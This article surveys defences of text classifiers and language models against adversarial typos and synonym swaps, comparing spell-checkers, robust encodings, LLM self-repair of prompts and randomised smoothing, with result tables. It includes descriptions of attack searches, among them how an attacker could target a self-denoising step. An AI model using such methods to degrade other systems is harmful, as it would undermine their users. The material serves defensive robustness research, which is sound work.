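The attacker could swap, drop or add inner letters, or replace an inner letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but could not change very common words or words shorter than four letters. The one-edit attack tried each permitted edit in turn until the answer changed. The two-edit attack kept the edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence, then tried every edit on the remaining words. Both attacks were adaptive because they searched for edits using the recogniser and classifier together.

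These are BERT's results at judging whether film reviews are positive:

| Defence | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral version lowers accuracy by 2 points on clean reviews and raises it by 29 under a one-edit attack, so it improves overall accuracy once more than about 6% of inputs come from such an attacker. For ordinary typos, the share would have to be far higher, because errors that weren't chosen to fool the model do much less harm.

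The rules of the attack also favour the defence, because the recogniser relies on the first and last letters of each word and the attacker may never alter them. When the attacker could only swap letters, the neutral version scored 88.3% with no swaps, one swap or two. Spammers can alter the first and last letters, and ordinary typists get last letters wrong too.

### Why a more accurate corrector can protect less

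The background version corrected spelling best. In a test with an error in nearly every longer word, it got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for the pass-through version, 10.6% for the neutral version and 11.2% for After the Deadline. However, the neutral version did better than the background version under attack.

Pruthi and colleagues explain this by a second property, *sensitivity*. To measure it, they made every permitted edit to one randomly chosen word in a sentence, ran the results through the recogniser, and divided the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of edits. If an attacker can misspell a word in 100 ways and the recogniser turns them into 30 different outputs, the attacker has 30 chances to fool the classifier. For a classifier like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with background and 11.3% with neutral.

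The comparison between pass-through and neutral is the clearest evidence, because their error rates are almost equal but their accuracy under one edit differs by 7 points. Background and neutral differ by only 2 points with one edit and half a point with two. The reversal is easier to see in an older classifier that worked on whole words. One edit reduced its accuracy to 58.6% without a defence, 59.6% with the background version and 63.2% with either of the others. This classifier receives every passed-through misspelling as the same "unknown", but the background recogniser turns some misspellings into different real words, and one of those may mislead it.

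When BERT had to judge whether the two sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same, replacing unknown words with "a" (the neutral version) cut accuracy on clean pairs from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. Pass-through, which leaves unknown words unchanged, did not lower accuracy on clean pairs and was also more accurate under one edit, at 84.5% against 82.5%. The neutral version was more accurate only under two edits, by one percentage point, or two sentence pairs.

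### One code for a word and all its typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested the neutral recogniser against a harder attack, which could make one spelling error in every word, again sparing the first and last letters. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. Averaged over six classification tasks, BERT with the recogniser scored 78.2% on clean text and 35.3% under attack, even though the search tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted versions.

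Their own method sorts the vocabulary into groups, gives each group one code, and gives every typo the code of a word it might have come from. It doesn't try to recover the intended word. The classifier is trained on the codes and never receives the original text. If all the typos of a word get the same code, none of them can change the answer.

The difficulty is that different words can share a typo. Take an invented vocabulary of three words, in which "great" makes up 70% of uses, "giant" 20% and "grant" 10%. The typo "grat" may be "great" without its "e" or "grant" without its "n", and "gant" may be "giant" or "grant". No single error turns "great" and "giant" into the same string. A typo with several possible sources gets the code of the most frequent one. Here are three ways to assign the codes:

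| Typed word | Three codes | Two codes | One code |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | great | great | great |
| grat | great | great | great |
| giant | giant | giant | great |
| gant | giant | giant | great |
| grant | grant | giant | great |

If "giant", "grant" and "great" each have their own code, an attacker can change the code by changing one letter of "giant" to make "grant". If all three share one code, no typo has any effect, but the classifier can no longer tell a giant ape from a great ape. The two-code version gives "giant" and "grant" the same code, so the classifier can't distinguish them, but it fully protects the two more common words, "giant" and "great". Only "grant" remains exposed, because its typo "grat" gets the code for "great".

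Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims *stability* and *fidelity*. Stability is high when a word's typos can reach few codes. In the example, the average number of reachable codes, weighted by word frequency, is 1.4 with three codes, 1.1 with two and 1.0 with one. Fidelity is high when different words keep different codes. The method measures the loss of fidelity by treating each word as a separate direction in space and each code as the frequency-weighted average of its words, then averaging the squared distance from each word to its code. This loss is 0 with three codes, 0.13 with two and 0.46 with one.

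A setting between 0 and 1 determines the balance between fidelity and stability. The researchers gave fidelity a weight of 0.3 and stability 0.7. With these weights, the combined score, where lower is better, is 0.98 for three codes, 0.81 for two and 0.84 for one, so two codes are best. For the real vocabulary of 100,000 words, their program starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the pair of groups that lowers the score most, until no merger lowers it further.

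| System | Clean | Under the search | Under every permitted typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 86.2% | 6.6% | too many to check |
| BERT with the recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | too many to check |
| Codes chosen for stability alone | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes balancing both aims | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The last column gives *certified accuracy*, the share of inputs answered correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation of a stated kind changes the answer. The researchers could calculate it because there were so few possible encodings to check. With the balanced codes, 66% of film reviews had only one possible encoding, however the attacker misspelled them.

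The balanced codes beat the purely stable ones even in the worst case, because an answer that is wrong on clean text cannot count as robust. On film reviews, moving the balance further towards fidelity first raised certified accuracy and then lowered it.

The balanced codes lower clean accuracy by 10 points compared with undefended BERT, a loss that is worthwhile if more than about 13% of inputs come from an attacker of this kind. Compared with the recogniser, they lower it by only 2 points. The loss varies by dataset. On MNLI, a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, a smaller set of the same type with two possible answers, certified accuracy was 49.8%, about what a program would score by always giving the same answer.

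Correcting spelling with a separate model suits classifiers much better than chatbots. A classifier can often put a review in the right category without knowing whether the writer meant "giant" or "grant", but a chatbot asked how to apply for a grant must identify that word correctly.

### Spell-checkers in front of current models

An ordinary spell-checker returns readable text, so it can also correct input for a chatbot, but it is less useful than it was in 2019. Sperduti and Moreo (2026) report in their survey, *Misspellings in natural language processing*, that some large language models, especially commercial ones, are already highly robust to misspellings, and that researchers have largely moved from building defences to measuring how robust these models are.

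Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) found in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* that six kinds of typing error lowered the accuracy of five smaller open models by 3% on average, relative to clean text. If 14% of prompts contain typos, the estimate for health searches that Joshi and colleagues cite, a perfect corrector would raise the number of right answers by about 0.4%. Spoiling one in 200 of the right answers on clean prompts would cancel that gain. If typos lowered accuracy by 10%, as in the harsher test of GPT-5.4, the corrector would have to spoil about one in 60 to cancel the gain.

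A spelling corrector may help more where a misspelling does damage before the model starts to answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program first finds documents related to the question, and the model then uses them to answer. A typo can make the search return the wrong documents, so the model may lack the facts it needs even if it interprets the question correctly.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2 with the correct query restored in the search alone, in the question shown to the model alone, or in both. Each repair improved the answers, and both together worked best. The gains are an upper limit, since a real corrector has to guess the correct query. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) suggests running a spell-checker on the query first but warns that it takes extra computing and wrongly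 flags new terms such as "agentic".

Amazon has measured how often real correctors guess wrong, though for music search rather than for a chatbot. Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, ran 1,618 queries through several systems, among them SymSpell, a fast program that looks for similar entries in a dictionary, and a small model that they had trained for the job:

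| Corrector | Correct queries left unchanged | All queries right afterwards | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymSpell | 65.1% | 22.2% | under 1 ms |
| Claude Haiku, given instructions only | 53.5% | 48.3% | about 800 ms |
| Amazon's trained model | 88.4% | 41.1% | under 4 ms |

SymSpell scored below 28.7%, the share of queries that were already correct, so it did worse than making no changes at all. Japanese is hard for such a program because users mix four scripts, each with its own typical errors. But Zhao and colleagues found that typos also disrupt language models more in languages with non-Latin scripts or little training data, so ready-made correctors may well be weakest in the languages where users most need them.

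Amazon's model did better partly because its makers included correctly spelled titles in its training data, to teach it to leave them alone. They also keep a list of verified corrections for popular queries, which overrides the model. They judged that changing a correct query annoys users more than missing a typo. The model attempted to correct only 72% of the misspelled queries, compared with 99% for Claude Haiku.

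### Names, drugs, code and dialect

A spell-checker compares words with a dictionary or with common usage, so the valid words it is most likely to change wrongly are unusual ones, such as names. Ai, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Named Entity Recognizers From Noisy Data With Retrieval Augmentation*, measured the effect on names. They added errors to a collection of texts called WNUT-17 and ran it through Hunspell, a spell-checker common in Linux applications. At the lightest level of noise, Hunspell raised the share of correct words from 68.9% to 72.8% but lowered the share of correct names from 44.8% to 43.6%. At the next level, it raised the share of correct names too, from 22.6% to 30.4%. Another corrector, natas, roughly halved the share of correct names at every level.

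Hunspell's net loss of about one point probably understates the damage it did to names. More than half of them were already misspelled at the lightest level, so some repairs probably offset the damage. In clean text, any change to a name would be a loss.

Correctors that use context make a different kind of mistake. According to the survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), large language models asked to correct spelling often replace uncommon but valid expressions with more common ones, and they also alter proper nouns and date formats. In one of its examples, the phrase for a graduation party contained one wrong character. The model changed a different character, so the phrase now meant a birthday party. This kind of error is worse than the original typo because the sentence now reads naturally, which leaves the next model no sign of a mistake to detect.

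Spelling correction could be dangerous with drug names, though there is no error rate to cite here. "Quinidine", a drug for irregular heartbeat, is two letters longer than "quinine", a drug for malaria. A corrector with only "quinine" in its dictionary might change "quinidine" to "quinine", and the chatbot would then give accurate advice about the wrong medicine.

Program code is full of strings that no dictionary lists, such as the variable name "usr_cnt", and changing one of them in a single place can stop the program from running. The closest evidence comes from speech. Hu and colleagues cite research in which transcription software dropped underscores and replaced code terms with similar-sounding words, after which models had trouble understanding the code. (Dictation tools that rewrite whole requests can change far more than spelling.)

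A corrector also needs a standard to correct towards, which varies by dialect. Sperduti and Moreo point out that "labour" is right in Britain but a mistake in the United States. They add that standardising a text can remove dialect that matters to the task, for example when a translator wants to keep the way a character in a novel speaks.

### Synonyms pass straight through

Even a corrector that considers context misses synonyms like those that TextFooler inserts, because a good synonym fits the sentence. Such a corrector may catch a typo that forms a real word, such as "form" for "from", because that word does not fit.

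This gap is large because replaced words did more harm than misspelled ones in PromptRobust. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) also concludes that models that write code are more vulnerable to changed words than to changed characters, though results varied by model. For the small model InCoder-1B, for example, one character-level change lowered performance by 23.5% and one word-level change lowered it by 17.6%.

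Jones and colleagues write that their codes would extend easily to synonyms, which could share a code as typos do, but they did not test this. Sharing codes would probably lose more meaning with synonyms than it did with typos. "Bright" can mean "clever" or "sunny", so codes chosen only for stability would group all three words, and the model would receive the same input for "a clever film" and "a sunny film".

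## Asking the language model to repair the prompt before answering

In *self-denoising*, the model that will do the task is first asked to restore the damaged text, and then answers the restored version. A spell-checker cannot correct "calculate the address" to "calculate the answer", but a language model may infer the intended word from the rest of the prompt.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared self-denoising with several other defences. Like the PromptRobust researchers, they damaged only the instruction, not the items. They tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, on three tasks with six instructions each: judging grammar, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and sorting film reviews.

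For each instruction, a worst-case search kept adding the edit that lowered accuracy most until it used up its query budget. Some searches used DeepWordBug's misspellings ("clahsify" for "classify") and others used TextFooler's word replacements ("Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment"). The searches could not change the answer labels or very common words.

### How each method works

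The self-denoising prompt tells the model that an attack may have altered the sentence, asks for the original, and lists words to leave alone. It also includes three worked examples. In one, the model has to turn "the offered penalty" back into "the given sentences", because the synonym search had replaced "sentences" with a synonym for the punishment sense of the word.

The iterated form feeds the repaired instruction back in with the same request until the instruction stops changing, for at most five rounds. For the fine-tuned form, the researchers used 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts to train the model to make repairs, then ran it repeatedly in the same way. They trained it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding small matrices to a fixed model. The training texts came from other tasks, but the attacks DeepWordBug and TextFooler had altered some of them, so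 the test does not show how the fine-tuned form would handle an unfamiliar attack.

*Instruction ensembling* uses the same repair prompt. The model writes five repairs with some randomness and answers every item once with each repair. The most common label for each item becomes the final answer.

*Perplexity smoothing* replaces words one at a time instead of asking the language model to repair the prompt. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and damaged text tends to score high. The method ranks the words by how much the perplexity changes when each one is deleted. It hides the top-ranked word, has a small model suggest five replacements, and keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity. It then moves on to the next word, up to a limit of ten.

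*Representation alignment* changes the model instead of the text. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, and each layer transforms them. The researchers added LoRA matrices and trained them so that a damaged instruction would produce nearly the same numbers as the clean one. They matched the numbers halfway through Llama 3 and at the end of the part of Flan-T5 that reads the input.

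### Typos are easier to repair than synonyms

These results are averaged over both models and all three tasks. The improvement is the relative fall in PDR, the share of clean accuracy lost when the prompt is damaged.

| Method | PDR, synonyms | PDR, typos | Average improvement | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | | 80.1% |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% | 79.3% |
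| Instruction ensembling | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% | 79.8% |
| Self-denoising, one round | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, iterated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and iterated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% | 79.1% |

A single round of self-denoising removed 79% of the loss from typos but only 25% of the loss from synonyms. A typo such as "Clahsify" has one plausible original, while a synonym substitution such as "Estimating the emotion" is already readable and could have come from many different phrases. Further rounds added little. Fine-tuning helped a great deal with synonyms, but the fine-tuned model repaired typos less well than the model without fine-tuning.

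Perplexity smoothing made results worse for both kinds of damage. One likely reason is that it hides a misspelled word before looking for a replacement, so it can't use the letters that would have identified the word. A fluent replacement can also have a different meaning from the original word.

These PDR figures are relative to the defended model's own accuracy on clean instructions, so they cannot show whether the defence lowered that accuracy. The last column shows this change, which Agrawal and colleagues report separately. Self-denoising lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points, and the fine-tuned form lowered it by one point.

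Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of it that remains after an attack gives a rough estimate of robust accuracy: 70.0% with no defence, 74.4% with iterated self-denoising and 75.1% with the fine-tuned form. By that estimate, the fine-tuned form gives more right answers than the iterated one only when an attacker has damaged more than half of the instructions, so its lead in PDR matters little for most uses.

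The clean test was also easy. It covered 18 short, tidy instructions, and the methods made few substantial changes to them. A developer can proofread such instructions once, by hand. Repairing what users type is harder and more useful, since their text is different every time and nobody checks it first.

### Correcting the question and then guiding the answer

In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) repaired the questions themselves. Their two-stage method, also called Robustness of Prompting, uses a language model to write the prompt for each stage.

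For the correction stage, GPT-4o damages some training questions. It then receives the damaged and clean versions and works out a prompt that would turn the damaged version into the clean one. This correction prompt goes in front of each new question. For the guidance stage, GPT-4o works out a second prompt in the same way from corrected questions and their answers. The answering model, usually GPT-3.5, receives this guidance prompt with the corrected question.

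The researchers compared the method with plain questions and with *chain-of-thought* prompting, which shows the model examples of step-by-step reasoning. These are GPT-3.5's average scores on six sets of arithmetic problems:

| Damage to the question | No defence | Chain-of-thought | Robustness of Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters ("tīmês") | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
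| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Sound-alike words ("bee" for "be") | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |
| None (clean) | 84.3% | not tested | not tested |

The method had the highest average in every row, but its lead over chain-of-thought was between 0.3 and 2.7 points, except for irrelevant sentences, which change a question's content more than its wording.

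The method also did worse than no defence in some cases. On AddSub, a set of 395 addition and subtraction problems, GPT-3.5 scored 88.1% without a defence and 82.5% with the method when the prompts contained look-alike characters. When the words were out of order, the scores were 88.6% and 84.6%. On commonsense questions containing an irrelevant sentence, the method lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 70.8%. AddSub problems are simple and GPT-3.5 lost little accuracy to the damage, so the method could recover few answers, while bad corrections could make many correct answers wrong.

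Mu and colleagues never ran the method on clean questions. The 84.3% in the last row is GPT-3.5's score without it, so the method's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Without those figures, it is also hard to tell what produced the gains. On MultiArith, another arithmetic set, GPT-3.5 scored 90.5% on clean questions with no defence but 95.0% on scrambled ones with the method. Repair alone can at best restore the clean question, so some of the improvement there must come from better prompting, which might have raised the clean score too.

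When the two stages were tested separately on scrambled letters, correction produced nearly all of the gain. Accuracy across three datasets averaged 72.1% with no defence, 71.9% with guidance alone, 76.5% with correction alone and about 77% with both. With sound-alike words, guidance contributed more.

Correction by a language model also beat an ordinary spell-checker. On one-equation problems from SingleEq with scrambled letters, the Python program pyspellchecker lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%, while the language model's correction stage alone raised it to 94.7%. The spell-checker improved accuracy in the other five comparisons, but always by less than the full method.

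The experiment favoured the method by giving each kind of damage its own correction prompt. The prompt for irrelevant sentences is an instruction to simplify the problem by "removing any extraneous details", which makes sense only if the question is known to contain some. A real system would need a single prompt for all its users, and one that deletes whatever looks irrelevant could easily remove a condition that matters.

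Second, GPT-3.5 had help from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote both prompts and may also have made the corrections. The paper's description gives GPT-4o as an example of a model that could make them, but in the formulas the answering model makes them. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4o, the average gain on three datasets fell from 6.3 points to 3.7. On GSM8K with scrambled letters, the result was then slightly worse than with no defence.

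Stronger answering models had less accuracy to recover. Mu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on AQUA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra questions. Scrambled letters lowered the three models' average score from 82.8% to 81.5%, and the method brought it back to 82.8%. For o3-mini, the method lowered the score from 84.65% to 84.25%, a difference of one question.

### When there is nothing to repair

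The earlier *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) did measure the effect on clean questions. Three models repaired 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before Mistral 7B answered them. The percentages in the first column are the approximate shares of words with errors.

| Questions | No repair | Repair by ChatGPT-3.5 | Repair by Mistral 7B itself | Repair by Llama 2 7B |
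|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| 5% typos | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.3% | 46.2% |
| 15% typos | 46.7% | 49.7% | 47.7% | 44.2% |
| 25% typos | 44.6% | 51.0% | 47.6% | 44.1% |
| 35% typos | 42.4% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 42.3% |

When Mistral repaired questions before answering them, it scored 3.8 points lower on clean questions and 0.5 to 3 points higher on misspelled ones. Even with the typos where repair helped most, it would raise the overall score only if more than 56% of questions contained them. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check 500 real messages to a chatbot, and it found typos, grammar mistakes or irrelevant content in just over 40%. Having Mistral repair every question would therefore probably have produced fewer right answers than leaving the questions alone.

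ChatGPT-3.5's repairs did not measurably lower accuracy on clean questions and recovered most of the accuracy lost to typos. Llama 2's repairs lowered accuracy in every row because they introduced errors. For example, when a question described a firm moving a factory from the United States to Brazil and asked how this would affect the two countries' gross domestic product, Llama 2 kept the sentence about the move but dropped the question. Mistral's mistakes were milder, such as changing "Darwin's mechanism" to "Darwin's theory". Wang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, to do the repairs, but it could not reliably interpret the instructions.

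A small 2024 test, *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, examined how the difficulty of a typo affects its repair. The experimenter put typos into the key word of commonsense questions. GPT-3.5 got 88.8% right when it answered directly and 92.0% when it corrected the question first. The gain came mostly from easy cases, where the typo was slight or the context made the word obvious. With harder typos, the model often chose a wrong word, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly from the misspelled text.

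This test could not detect harm to clean input either, because it left out questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong without typos and questions that the typo program left unchanged. But the experimenter noticed GPT-3.5 correcting mistakes that were not there. It did so less often when the prompt said the question "may or may not" contain errors than when the prompt said only "may".

### Results on programming tasks

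Two groups have since tried iterated self-denoising on requests for code, and neither found it reliable. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, tested it on CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They used only prompts where the damage had lowered the success rate by at least 30 points, which left a lot of room for improvement. Self-denoising still lowered the success rate in six of eight comparisons.

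When prompts had missing and mistyped letters, repair raised Qwen's success rate from 19.0% to 44.4% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but lowered it from 30.0% to 1.4% on HumanEval, whose prompts are longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama repaired badly because it had no training in following instructions, and that repair is more likely to change the meaning of a longer prompt. The first explanation does not apply to Qwen. HumanEval prompts also contain code, including the first line of the function that the model must complete, so a repair that altered or dropped this line could make an otherwise correct program fail.

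In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested iterated self-denoising on three coding models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They altered three sets of tasks in three ways, with keyboard typos, synonyms and complete paraphrases, for 27 comparisons in total. The average effect was almost exactly zero, with a gain of about a point on typos and a loss of about a point on paraphrases.

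A much larger repairer, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not solve the problem. On average, its repairs raised scores by 0.8 points when the prompts contained typos but lowered them by 12.6 points when the prompts were paraphrases. A paraphrase has no mistakes to correct, so this loss roughly measures the harm that repair does to clean input. In the worst case, the smallest model's success rate on MBPP fell from 46.6% to 0.2%, or one task out of 500. Such a large drop suggests that the rewritten prompts had lost something the model or the grading program needed, such as a function name, rather than that the repairer had misread almost every task.

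These results qualify the encouraging ones from ChatGPT-3.5. A strong model can safely repair an exam question because small changes in wording rarely matter there, but a program must meet every detail of its specification, so a small change to that wording can make the code wrong.

Yang and colleagues discard a repair and keep the original prompt if the repair changes the prompt's length by more than half. With the smallest model and misspelled HumanEval prompts, this check rejected 74% of repairs. It would not catch a repair that swaps one word for another of similar length. Their own method uses repair only during training. The model uses repaired copies of unlabelled prompts to work out a likely solution, then learns to produce something similar from the damaged originals. When it later answers a user, it reads the prompt as typed. The method raised success rates by 3 to 4 points on average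 but required extra training. The smallest model also improved by about 3 points on clean prompts, so part of the gain probably comes from better coding in general.

Newer models could still benefit from a good repair. With keyboard typos in about a third of the words, GPT-5's success rate on HumanEval fell from 97.6% to 87.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 98.2% to 95.1%. Yang and colleagues did not test repair on either model.

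### Repairing the question within the answer

A model can also write out the corrected question at the start of its reply and then solve it, which avoids a separate call and keeps the original text in its context. When Mu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to do this, it scored lower than it did with no defence in four of six tests, the same in one and higher in one.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) got much better results from repair when they inserted an invisible character after every visible one in GSM8K problems, a trick meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4%. Telling it to remove the meaningless characters before answering raised accuracy to 66.0%, and one worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 10.0% on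 the damaged problems and 50.8% with the example.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they damaged the text in different ways. Invisible characters leave every real letter in place, so the model can recover the original by removing them, and the instruction told it exactly what to remove. When letters are scrambled, the model has to guess the original. Even in Zhuo and colleagues' test, 17% of Qwen's replies to the instruction contained a faulty rewrite. Of those, 28% reached the right answer, compared with 76% of the replies with a correct rewrite. The faulty rewrites probably do not explain the whole gap, because hard problems may be harder both to copy and to solve.

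Step-by-step reasoning may be safer than explicit repair when the model has to guess. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested typos in the letters that make up Korean syllables. Running a correction model first or warning the model about typos did not reliably help, and each sometimes lowered accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy on both misspelled and clean questions, but it allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens, while the other methods allowed eight.

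### Extra calls and delay

The compute needed for repair depends on what needs repairing. A system can repair a fixed instruction once and reuse it for thousands of items, so even five rounds of repair add almost no compute per item. Instruction ensembling takes much more because it answers every item five times.

Each user question needs its own repair. On AQUA, Mu and colleagues found that their method used between 1.7 and 3 times as many tokens per question as no defence. These figures overstate token use for a busy service because they include writing the two prompts, which happens only once. With scrambled letters, that step took nearly half of the tokens. Without it, the method used about 795 tokens per question, compared with 628 for no defence and 1,104 for chain-of-thought.

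Repairing the prompt also causes a delay that token counts don't measure. The model must finish writing the repaired text before it can start on the answer, so the wait grows with the length of the prompt. A one-line question adds little, but a user who pastes in a ten-page report would have to wait for the model to copy it all out. Repeating the repair until the text stops changing makes the wait longer, because a damaged prompt needs at least one round to fix it and another to confirm that nothing more changes.

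### Attacks on the repair step

None of the groups that experimented with language models reports an adaptive attack, which is a search for damaging wording run with the repair step in place. Agrawal and colleagues used a worst-case search, but they describe no search against the defended system. Mu and colleagues call their damaged questions adversarial, but GPT-4o produced them by rewriting each question in a given style, with no check of which version hurt the answering model most. The other groups used random or imitated errors.

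*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) used a language model to rewrite attacked texts before a separate classifier sorted them, which improved the classifiers' performance under attack by over 65%. The language model didn't need to know what the attack was, but this doesn't mean the defence would withstand an attacker who knows about the rewriting step, which is a harder test.

An older system seems to have been tested that way. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) rebuilt each text several times with a model that fills in hidden words before classifying it. The paper shows one altered text that TextFooler produced against the plain classifier and another that it produced against the system with repair, which suggests that TextFooler's search ran against each separately.

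An attacker could do the same to self-denoising. Agrawal and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely output, so it always repairs a given misspelling the same way. The attacker could therefore search for misspellings that it repairs wrongly, as with a spelling corrector. Each attempt would require an extra call to the model, which would slow the search but not prevent it.

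## Voting over many randomly altered copies of the input

*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of the input, alters each one at random, runs the model on every copy, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a word or two, many copies will no longer contain those words, and the answers to these copies can outvote the rest. The randomness makes the system less predictable than a repair step that always treats the same text the same way.

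In symbols, let f(z) be the model's answer to a text z, and let M(x) be a randomly altered copy of the input x. The system's answer is then

g(x) = the answer c for which the probability that f(M(x)) = c is highest

A long text has too many possible copies to try them all, so the system estimates these probabilities from a sample.

A large enough majority also guarantees that changing up to a certain number of words would not alter the answer. Voting requires only the model's answers, so it can in principle work with a commercial model, whereas guarantees from special training require access to the model's weights.

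### How a majority becomes a guarantee

If each copy of the ten-word review "The plot was dull and the acting was even worse" hides seven words and shows three, there are 120 ways to choose the visible words, and 84 of them leave out "dull". An attacker who changes "dull" therefore leaves 70% of the possible copies unchanged, and the model classifies those as before. At worst, the attacker flips the votes from the other 30%. So if "negative" had more than 80% of the votes on the original review, it still has more than half after the attack.

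For an input of *n* words, with *k* of them visible in each copy and *d* of them changed by the attacker, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If *p* is the winning answer's share of the votes, the answer is safe when p − Δ > 0.5. For ten words, this gives:

| Words hidden | Copies that miss one changed word | Majority needed, one word changed | Majority needed, two words changed |
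|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 6 | 60% | over 90% | impossible |
| 7 | 70% | over 80% | impossible |
| 8 | 80% | over 70% | over 88% |
| 9 | 90% | over 60% | over 70% |

Guaranteeing that one changed word cannot alter the result of the vote requires hiding more than half of the text in each copy. Hiding more words lowers the majority needed for the guarantee but makes each copy harder for the model to answer correctly. For example, if nine words of a ten-word text are hidden, the only word left may be "the".

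The system also has to allow for sampling error. If 83 of 100 copies get the answer "negative", the true share among all possible copies could be as low as about 76%, which is not enough when seven words are hidden. If 4,150 of 5,000 copies do, which is also 83%, the true share is almost certainly above 80%.

### Random synonyms and random masks

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) alters each copy by replacing every word with a random choice from that word's list of up to 100 related words. The guarantee depends on how much these lists overlap. If "dull" and "boring" have 95 of their 100 replacements in common, an attacker who swaps one for the other can change at most 5% of the votes, so a label that leads by more than 10 percentage points will still win. If the two lists are identical, the swap has no effect, as when two words share one of Jones and colleagues' codes.

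SAFER's certificate holds even if the attacker replaces every word at once. On IMDB film reviews, BERT with SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.4%, while TextFooler cut the accuracy of undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. With a simpler network, accuracy depended on the length of the lists. Lists of 20 words gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy, lists of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%. The main weakness is that the certificate covers only synonyms from a table the defender already has, so it does not cover typos or synonyms missing from that table.

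RanMASK, the method of Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hides words as in the worked example, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker's replacement is a synonym, a typo or nonsense. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on texts with hidden words and tested it on AG News (news items sorted into four topics) and SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled positive or negative). The last column gives the number of changed words that the published certificates cover for at least half of the texts.

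| Dataset | Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Changed words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 70% | 94.5% | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

The average AG News item has 43 words, many of which reveal its topic, so the model can usually classify it from the four words left when 90% are hidden. But the sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "love", which would be missing from most copies at that rate.

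These certificates are probably too generous. Zeng and colleagues replace the condition p − Δ > 0.5 with a looser one, p − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the winning answer's share of the votes, before any attack, among copies that show the words to be changed. The looser condition is valid if β is known, but they set β equal to p, which assumes that the winning answer gets the same share among those copies as among all copies. They checked this assumption for words chosen at random, but an attacker picks the words that matter most.

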